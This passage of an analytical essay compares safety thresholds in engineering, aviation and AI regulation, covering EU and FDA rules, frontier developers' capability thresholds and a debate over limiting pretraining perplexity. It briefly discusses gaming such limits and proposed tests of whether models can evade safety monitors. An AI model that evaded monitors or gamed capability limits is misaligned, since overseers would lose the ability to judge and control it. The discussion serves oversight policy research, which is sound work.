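Hur and colleagues did not measure quality or safety, and the effect of licensing on wages does not show whether it keeps out dangerous engineers. That effect is weak, probably because licensed engineers compete with unlicensed ones. In 2012, only 31% of civil engineers and 9% of electrical engineers held a licence.

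There is very little evidence linking engineers' examination scores to later failures. Even Stuart Walesh, an engineer who strongly supports licensing, acknowledges in Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022) that nobody has yet produced data showing that exemptions from licensing cause harm. He relies instead on judgement, and lists disasters at organizations that did not have to put licensed engineers in charge, including the Challenger explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The list has no comparison group, and disasters also happen under licensed engineers. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people, and the engineers responsible later lost their licences.

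Better evidence would be hard to collect. Failures are rare and may come decades after the design. Engineers also work in teams, so a collapse may involve a designer, a checker, a contractor and an inspector, and attributing it to one person is even harder than attributing a hospital death to one doctor. Range restriction is a problem here too. Researchers who know only who passed also have no scores to compare.

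Many engineers also never need a licence, because many states exempt those who work for manufacturers or utilities. Musselman and colleagues put the number of licensed engineers at about 475,000, compared with 1.7 million Americans with engineering degrees. Because unlicensed engineers can practise legally, they could in principle be compared with licensed ones, a comparison that medicine lacks. But unlicensed engineers tend to design cars and electronics, while licensed engineers design more bridges and buildings. Comparing the same industry across states would be fairer, but researchers would need to agree on which states to compare. Musselman and colleagues counted 14 jurisdictions with no exemption for manufacturers, whereas Walesh counts only two states with no exemption of any kind.

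### The same data and very different answers

Prediction exercises show variation between practitioners more directly. The organizers give everyone the same data, ask for a forecast and then run the test. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) describes one near Ballina in Australia. The organizers built two almost identical square concrete foundations, each 1.8 metres wide, on soft clay and piled concrete blocks on them until the ground gave way. Participants had extensive laboratory and field measurements of the soil. Of the 50 predictions, 23 came from industry, 16 from academics and 11 from undergraduates.

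| Quantity | Measured | Lowest prediction | Median prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load at failure (kilonewtons) | 205 | 130 | 331 | 2,240 |
| Settlement at a quarter of that load (mm) | 3 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 877 |
| Settlement at half of that load (mm) | 6 | 0.1 | 25 | over 1,200 |

Only about 10% of the predictions came within 20% of the true failure load, and 82% were too high. Accuracy was not strongly related to whether participants were practitioners, academics or students. Doherty and colleagues did not report who held a licence, so the results do not strictly measure the spread among licensed engineers, although the task was routine for the profession.

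The data were good enough for the job. When Doherty and colleagues put each of six kinds of strength measurement into a simple computer model, the results were between 26% too low and 33% too high, and three of them were within about 5%. Nor could they find a method that reliably did better. The best and worst predictions of the failure load used the same textbook formula:

Q = A(N<sub>c</sub>s<sub>u</sub> + qN<sub>q</sub>)

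Here A is the area of the foundation, s<sub>u</sub> is the strength of the soil, q is the pressure from soil beside the foundation, and N<sub>c</sub> and N<sub>q</sub> are standard factors. The best participant used a soil strength of 10 kilopascals, set N<sub>c</sub> to 6 and, because there was a gap around the foundation, dropped the second term. This gives 3.24 × 6 × 10 = 194 kilonewtons, which the participant rounded up to 200. With the other values unchanged, a result of 2,240 would require soil more than eleven times as strong. The values used in the worst submission were unclear.

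In a second exercise at the site, academics and practitioners submitted 28 predictions of how an embankment three metres high would behave, according to Pineda, Kelly and colleagues (2019) in *The Ballina soft soil Field Testing Facility*. The predicted settlement after three years appears to have ranged from 0.45 to 1.40 metres and was generally too low. Pineda and colleagues also blame the choice of soil values, which they found highly subjective, with some practitioners relying on experience and rules of thumb.

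The geotechnical engineer Mark Randolph argued in 2003 that in many soils engineers may never predict the capacity of piles, the long columns driven into the ground under heavy structures, to within better than about 30% on average. But an error of that size cannot explain a seventeenfold spread in predictions made from identical data.

Despite this, buildings rarely fall down, partly because engineers traditionally divide a foundation's predicted capacity by a safety factor of about 3 to set the load they allow. If all 50 participants had done so, three would have approved a load greater than the ground at Ballina could bear. A factor of 2 would have raised that number to 17. The median participant, aiming for a factor of 3, would have ended up with an actual factor of 1.9. These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, since designers choose cautious soil values and colleagues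 check their work. But they show that a safety margin meant for uncertain ground also covers a good deal of variation between engineers.

### Characteristic strength

A single safety factor treats a consistent material and an erratic one alike. Modern design codes therefore start from the characteristic strength. In the Eurocodes, the European rules for structures, this is the strength that only 5% of samples fall below. If strengths follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the characteristic strength is

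f<sub>k</sub> = m − 1.645s.

Suppose two concretes both have a mean strength of 40 megapascals (MPa), but the first has a standard deviation of 3 MPa and the second 8 MPa. Their characteristic strengths are 35.1 and 26.8 MPa. The designer divides both by the same further safety factor, so a plain column of the second concrete needs 31% more area to carry the same load. Under the same 5% rule, triage system B would count as 59% accurate, because its weak type makes up 10% of cases.

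The rule also gives producers a reason to reduce the spread. To sell concrete with a characteristic strength of 30 MPa, the first producer can aim for a mean of 34.9 MPa, while the second must aim for 43.2 MPa, which usually takes more cement.

An engineer who has tested only a few samples must also assume a lower strength. The figure of 1.645 applies when the engineer knows the true mean and spread. When the engineer has to estimate both from samples, the Eurocode method replaces it with 1.92 for ten samples and 3.37 for three. If the second concrete's samples had the same mean and spread as above, its characteristic strength would be 24.6 MPa with ten samples and 13.0 MPa with three.

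The concrete is still either accepted or rejected. Under one European rule for continuous production, the average of at least 15 test results must exceed the characteristic strength by 1.48 standard deviations, and no single result may fall more than 4 MPa below that strength. For a required characteristic strength of 30 MPa, the first concrete would need an average of 34.4 MPa and would pass, while the second would need 41.8 MPa and would fail.

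### The reliability index

Nobody would accept a building with a 5% chance of collapse, and the load varies as well as the strength. The reliability index, written β, takes both into account. If strength and load are independent and follow bell curves, then

β = (m<sub>R</sub> − m<sub>S</sub>) / √(s<sub>R</sub>² + s<sub>S</sub>²),

where R stands for the strength and S for the stress that the load produces. The index is the average safety margin divided by the standard deviation of that margin. The probability of failure is the share of a standard bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the mean.

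Suppose the load puts an average stress of 20 MPa on the column, with a standard deviation of 3 MPa. Both concretes have an average strength of twice that stress, so a traditional safety factor calculated from the averages would be 2 for both.

| | First concrete | Second concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 40 MPa | 40 MPa |
| Standard deviation | 3 MPa | 8 MPa |
| Characteristic strength | 35.1 MPa | 26.8 MPa |
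| Reliability index | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Probability of failure | about 1 in 800,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The Eurocode's recommended targets depend on the consequences of failure. Over 50 years, the target is 3.8 for ordinary homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. It is 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter and 4.3 for structures such as grandstands, where a collapse could kill many people. If the stress in the example were the highest expected in 50 years, the first concrete would meet the target for grandstands, but the second would not meet even the target for farm buildings.

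These targets also help explain why nobody has tied examination scores to collapses. An engineer who designed 500 buildings exactly to the target of 3.8 could expect 0.036 failures among them over 50 years, or one failure for every 28 such engineers. By comparison, doctors in the Pennsylvania study of licensing scores had an average of 2.3 patient deaths each.

A calculated failure probability is useful for comparing designs and setting consistent margins, but it does not forecast how often buildings will collapse. It depends on the far end of an assumed curve, where there are hardly any samples, and it leaves out gross mistakes. The Eurocode's drafters acknowledge that human error strongly affects the real failure rate and that their calculation omits it. For instance, an engineer who overestimates soil strength tenfold can calculate an excellent reliability index for a foundation that will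 fail.

### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each type of failure in an airliner's systems, and they set lower limits for failures with worse consequences. European guidance for large airliners uses the following classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
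| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures combined to cause one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour.

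Manufacturers cannot demonstrate such a low rate by flying test aircraft, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a function is lost only if two computers both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared power supply, the probability rises to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes as well as multiply probabilities. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

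The severity class is a judgement, and a wrong one can invalidate the whole calculation. Walesh's list of disasters includes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers had classed unwanted activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, as less than catastrophic because they assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both accidents a sensor gave false readings, and the crews could not keep control.

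### Why tail criteria work here

Concrete suits a tail criterion because a sample closely resembles the product. A technician can fill a few test cylinders from the truck that supplies a building, crush them and learn something about the columns. Well-understood physics connects the strength of the cylinders to the load a column can carry. Soil is harder because every site is different and the engineer has to decide which measurements to trust. At Ballina, the physics worked reasonably well, and most of the spread came from deciding which measurements to trust.

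Inspection catches some of the problems that calculations miss. US bridges are generally inspected every two years, and airlines check and replace parts on a schedule. On the motorway bypass near the Ballina site, embankments up to 14 metres high sank by as much as 6.4 metres in three years. Kelly's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* reports that the design-stage forecasts of settlement were often wrong. The builders overcame the bad forecasts, although at a cost, by using the observational method, which means measuring the ground during construction and adjusting the work to match. This method works when warning signs appear while there is still time to act, as with slow settlement, but it offers much less protection against a sudden collapse.

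Software lacks several of these advantages. It doesn't wear out, so a programming error has no failure rate like that of a worn bearing. Two computers running the same program can also produce the same error at the same moment. Aviation regulators therefore ask manufacturers for evidence of how the program was specified, reviewed and tested, rather than for a calculated probability of software error. They require more evidence where an error could be catastrophic.

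## What the thresholds now applied to AI systems measure

Most rules for AI systems resemble aviation's rules for software more than its limits on how often parts may fail. They require evidence of how a developer built and tested a system but seldom set a maximum failure rate. They also serve two opposite purposes. A competence gate excludes systems that are not good enough for a job, while a hazard gate holds back systems that are too capable of causing serious harm.

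Of the two kinds of gate, one depends on where a system performs worst and the other on where it performs best. A hospital considering triage system B has to worry about the one case type on which B is right only 59% of the time. If the ten types were kinds of cyberattack, that weakness would be no reassurance, because an attacker could choose one of the nine kinds at which B succeeds 99% of the time.

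A model that completes a dangerous task in one run out of twenty has an average score of only 5%. But an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), if the runs are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked.

A developer that wants to release a model quickly benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas candidates in a licensing examination want a high score. The developer can get a low score just by testing carelessly, so evaluators of dangerous abilities have to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools and several attempts.

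### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's competence gate covers "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The requirements for these systems are law but do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The preamble to the Omnibus's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty of applying the requirements to late technical standards.

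A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so the developer of a triage system still had no official standard for measuring accuracy.

For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own system. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the provider chooses both. A provider could choose average accuracy with a threshold of 90%, which B would pass.

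Other provisions make that choice harder to defend. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, which is in effect a conjunctive rule. B's good results on nine case types therefore cannot make up for wrong advice on the tenth if the provider lists that advice as a separate hazard, but the provider decides what to list. The test data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the system. At the clinic where the tenth type makes up 30% of patients, B would average 87%, which is below the threshold.

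The Act requires providers to give a hospital much more information than a pass. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the measures used to assess it and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people. Infants with a fever are such a group, but people with chest pain are less obviously one. The instructions might therefore mention a weakness with chest pain only as a circumstance that affects accuracy, and only if the provider had looked for it. The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" but does not specify how many wordings or repeated runs a provider should test.

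*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major regulatory framework states acceptable risk as a number, and proposes a statistical certificate to fill the gap. One number for every high-risk use would make little sense, since mistakes in triage can kill, unlike most mistakes in hiring. But two providers of triage software could set quite different thresholds under the Act and both declare that they comply.

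### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, including AI software. Most AI devices reach the market because the company shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This comparison may not reveal a weakness that both devices share.

A device with no such predecessor needs evidence of its own. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. The trial set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software clears. Abràmoff et al. (2018) reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for 819 patients from ten primary care sites. The software met both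 targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true sensitivity might have been below 85%.

Separate accuracy targets for urgent and non-urgent patients give more information than a single average. Suppose that a fifth of the patients in each triage category are urgent. System A is right about 95% of urgent patients and 95% of non-urgent patients. System B's mistakes in the tenth category could involve mostly urgent patients or mostly non-urgent ones.

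| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| B, if it misses every urgent case of the tenth type | 89.1% | 96.5% |
| B, if it is wrong only about non-urgent cases of the tenth type | 99.1% | 94.0% |

All three rows have an average accuracy of 95%. The more dangerous version of B would fail a 90% sensitivity target, but nobody could tell from the two figures that one case type caused the failure. The other version would pass, even though it treats about half of the non-urgent patients of the tenth type as urgent.

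Results for subgroups would help, but companies often have not published them. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies analyse results by characteristics such as age, sex and race. As in the EU, these characteristics mostly define groups of patients, and B's weak type may not match any of those groups.

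The FDA can also approve changes to a device in advance. The company submits a plan that describes the changes, the tests it will run and the results it will require. It can then update the software without a new application as long as it keeps to the plan. This suits AI, which developers often retrain. But if the plan required only that the average not fall, it would allow an update that raised B's average from 95% to 96% while making B worse at recognizing heart attacks.

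### Capability thresholds

The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models set most of the hazard gates for them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The developer writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has crossed it, usually with advice from an internal safety group. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the following thresholds for help with weapons.

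| Framework | The model crosses the threshold if it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger protection against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
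| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Review of a written safety case before release |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, and all three companies set them for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defined its "High" level for AI research as help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

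None of these thresholds is a score. Evaluators have to turn each description into tests, such as questions about laboratory work or trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. The word "novice" also covers a wide range of people. A model might help the average novice very little but help the most able one in a hundred a great deal, and a trial with 40 participants could easily include none of them. (The chance of that is 67%.)

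Evaluators also cannot always tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied its stronger protections because it could not rule this out. This resembles the medical examiners' practice of adding a margin of error to the pass mark, except that here the margin counts against a high score instead of a low one.

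Capability is also only part of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) defines risk management as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level, and warns that AI developers' practices often fit poorly with established methods. Capability thresholds illustrate this mismatch because they describe what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try or how often the safeguards would fail. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure.

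The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers who follow it define their own tiers of risk, mainly by measurable capabilities, and state in advance how much risk they would accept. They then report to the Commission's AI Office on each model's risks and their reasons for accepting them. The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but European Parliament Research notes that only official standards give developers a presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

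The threshold that triggers these duties is much cruder. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. These models appear to fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, but they would still exceed the EU's threshold if they took more than 10^25.

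### Written assessments and combined scores

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's safety cases and the reports under the EU code work similarly.

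A written assessment can describe uneven performance that a threshold hides. For example, it can explain that a model is excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning a long attack, and that the attack needs both skills. However, outsiders can't tell when a written assessment should have led to a refusal as easily as they can tell when a developer has missed a numerical limit, because the developer can explain away a bad test result in the text.

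Numbers have remained part of these assessments, too. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an especially capable model that it announced in April 2026, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score by means of item response theory, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In its usual form, this theory predicts a model's success rate on a benchmark as

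P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should succeed half the time. The method makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, because it estimates θ from any set of benchmarks.

The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability. If the ten types of triage case were ten equally difficult benchmarks, it would give A and B the same score. B's failure on the tenth would appear only as a poor fit between its predicted and actual results.

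The score is more useful for tracking progress. The scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which puts it roughly five months ahead. A jump like this might mean that AI is speeding up AI research, one of the dangers the thresholds cover, but one model above the trend is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

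### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different kind of number, perplexity, and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements, although they would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. This stage is pretraining. To test the result, they show the model text that was not in the collection and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss and perplexity are

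L = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> and perplexity = e<sup>L</sup>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to token i. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, so people in this debate use the words almost interchangeably.

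Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. Each company could also adopt the limits by itself.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin (2026)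 points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Benchmarks go out of date once models solve nearly all of their questions, while perplexity can keep falling. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that a limit on perplexity is also more concrete than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

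Perplexity is an average over every token in the test text, which makes it an extreme case of compensatory scoring: better predictions of recipes can offset worse predictions of chemistry. It also doesn't show which dangerous abilities appear at a given level of loss. Pachocki acknowledged this gap between perplexity and practical tests, along with three other problems: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

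Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat with a model that never produced the letter Z. The model would be nearly as useful as before, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could choose unusual training data or a new way of dividing text into tokens and plausibly deny cheating. A limit on pretraining would also let companies accumulate better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the rule.

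They still support the proposal if a competent third party enforces it, because they think almost any slowdown would help and that the rules could improve with experience. This position is reasonable for a measure meant to slow progress, which doesn't need to rank every model correctly. Accuracy matters much more when deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, and that limiting it would give companies time to find better training methods and encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward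 a model for good results on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

OpenAI's models provide the best evidence for the first objection. Faisal reports their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

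GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

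Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not show that it is safe. This is a serious defect in a hazard gate, which has to catch models that are more dangerous than they look.

OpenAI's longer record also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern and still considers perplexity worth publishing.

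How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would cut the speed of progress roughly in half at most. The effect could be weaker, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

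The two companies disagree less than their posts might suggest. Pachocki had already named progress outside pretraining as a weakness and wanted measurements besides perplexity. Kaplan is willing to share loss figures and work on common measures. According to Faisal, Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results, since a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

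A capability score taken after training would have put o3 above GPT-4.5. But it would still be an average, so a model with one exceptional dangerous skill could stay under the limit. The tests of whether a model can evade monitors come closer to what a hazard gate needs, provided that evaluators report the model's most successful attempts as well as its usual ones.

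## How uneven AI performance is, and why copies differ from colleagues

OpenAI's researchers give much of their daily work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps. The agents' performance depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If these two kinds of work were equally common, the average would be 52%, which is 27 percentage points away from the rate for either one.

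Success also falls as tasks get longer. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise since March could come from better choices of task. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with unclear outcomes. If agents did badly on those tasks, the true rates are lower.

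### Test scores and paid work

The gap between tests and ordinary work is wider still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the index as a set of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare an agent's work on each project with that of a professional who was paid to do it, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. A second professional would probably also score below 100%, so 21% is not quite as poor as it looks.

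The best published result is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reports that this model solved two open problems in black hole physics, and it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. It still failed on nearly six in ten freelance projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index. None met the group's standard for its own employees, not even the two models at the top of the index.

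The index still seems useful for comparing models, since Fable 5.2 leads on both the index and the freelance projects. It is much less useful for judging whether the best model is good enough for a given job. Examiners of people can rely on experience for that judgment, because someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always follow a client's instructions about a spreadsheet, but nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

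AI performance is uneven partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added tasks with vaguer measures of success, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers have a similar complaint about their agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish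 nearly half of tasks* (2026).

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. In METR's original study, the horizon for 80% success was roughly five times shorter. If the same curve continued, the horizon for 99% success would be about 200 times shorter. A model with a ten-hour horizon would then be 80% reliable on two-hour tasks and 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes.

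That last figure is an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. It also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### Medical knowledge and medical help

Bean et al. (2026) tested whether a model that answers medical questions well also helps patients, as a hospital or health service might assume. Their randomized study included 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and participants said what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

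Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Many left out important symptoms, whereas a good doctor or triage nurse asks about what the patient has not mentioned. Others received a correct suggestion mixed with wrong ones and chose a wrong one. Bean et al. also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but neither the simulations nor standard medical test questions predicted how badly real people would do.

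All three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. Even if the numbers change, a hospital that buys software for patients to use will probably still need to test it with patients, since testing the model alone overestimated diagnostic performance by about 60 percentage points.

Professionals don't automatically do better when they can use an AI model. Goh et al. (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

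The most encouraging contrary result comes from Korom et al. (2025), a group that included OpenAI staff, who studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Because the tool read what the clinician was already writing, it didn't rely on anyone to think of a question or describe symptoms well. So the same kind of model can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who uses it and how.

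Weaknesses in particular types of case also occur in real triage software. Ramaswamy et al. (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Its advice was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. The 52% figure deserves some caution because 960 answers about 60 cases provide less evidence than answers about 960 separate cases would. But the pattern resembles that of triage system B, which is excellent on nine types of case and poor on the tenth.

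### Wordings and repeated runs

In the study by Bean et al., two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Gourabathina et al. (2025) tested this kind of sensitivity by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages, while leaving the medical facts unchanged. These changes made four language models about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. This is worse than random noise, because anxious patients and those who write poorly would systematically get less care.

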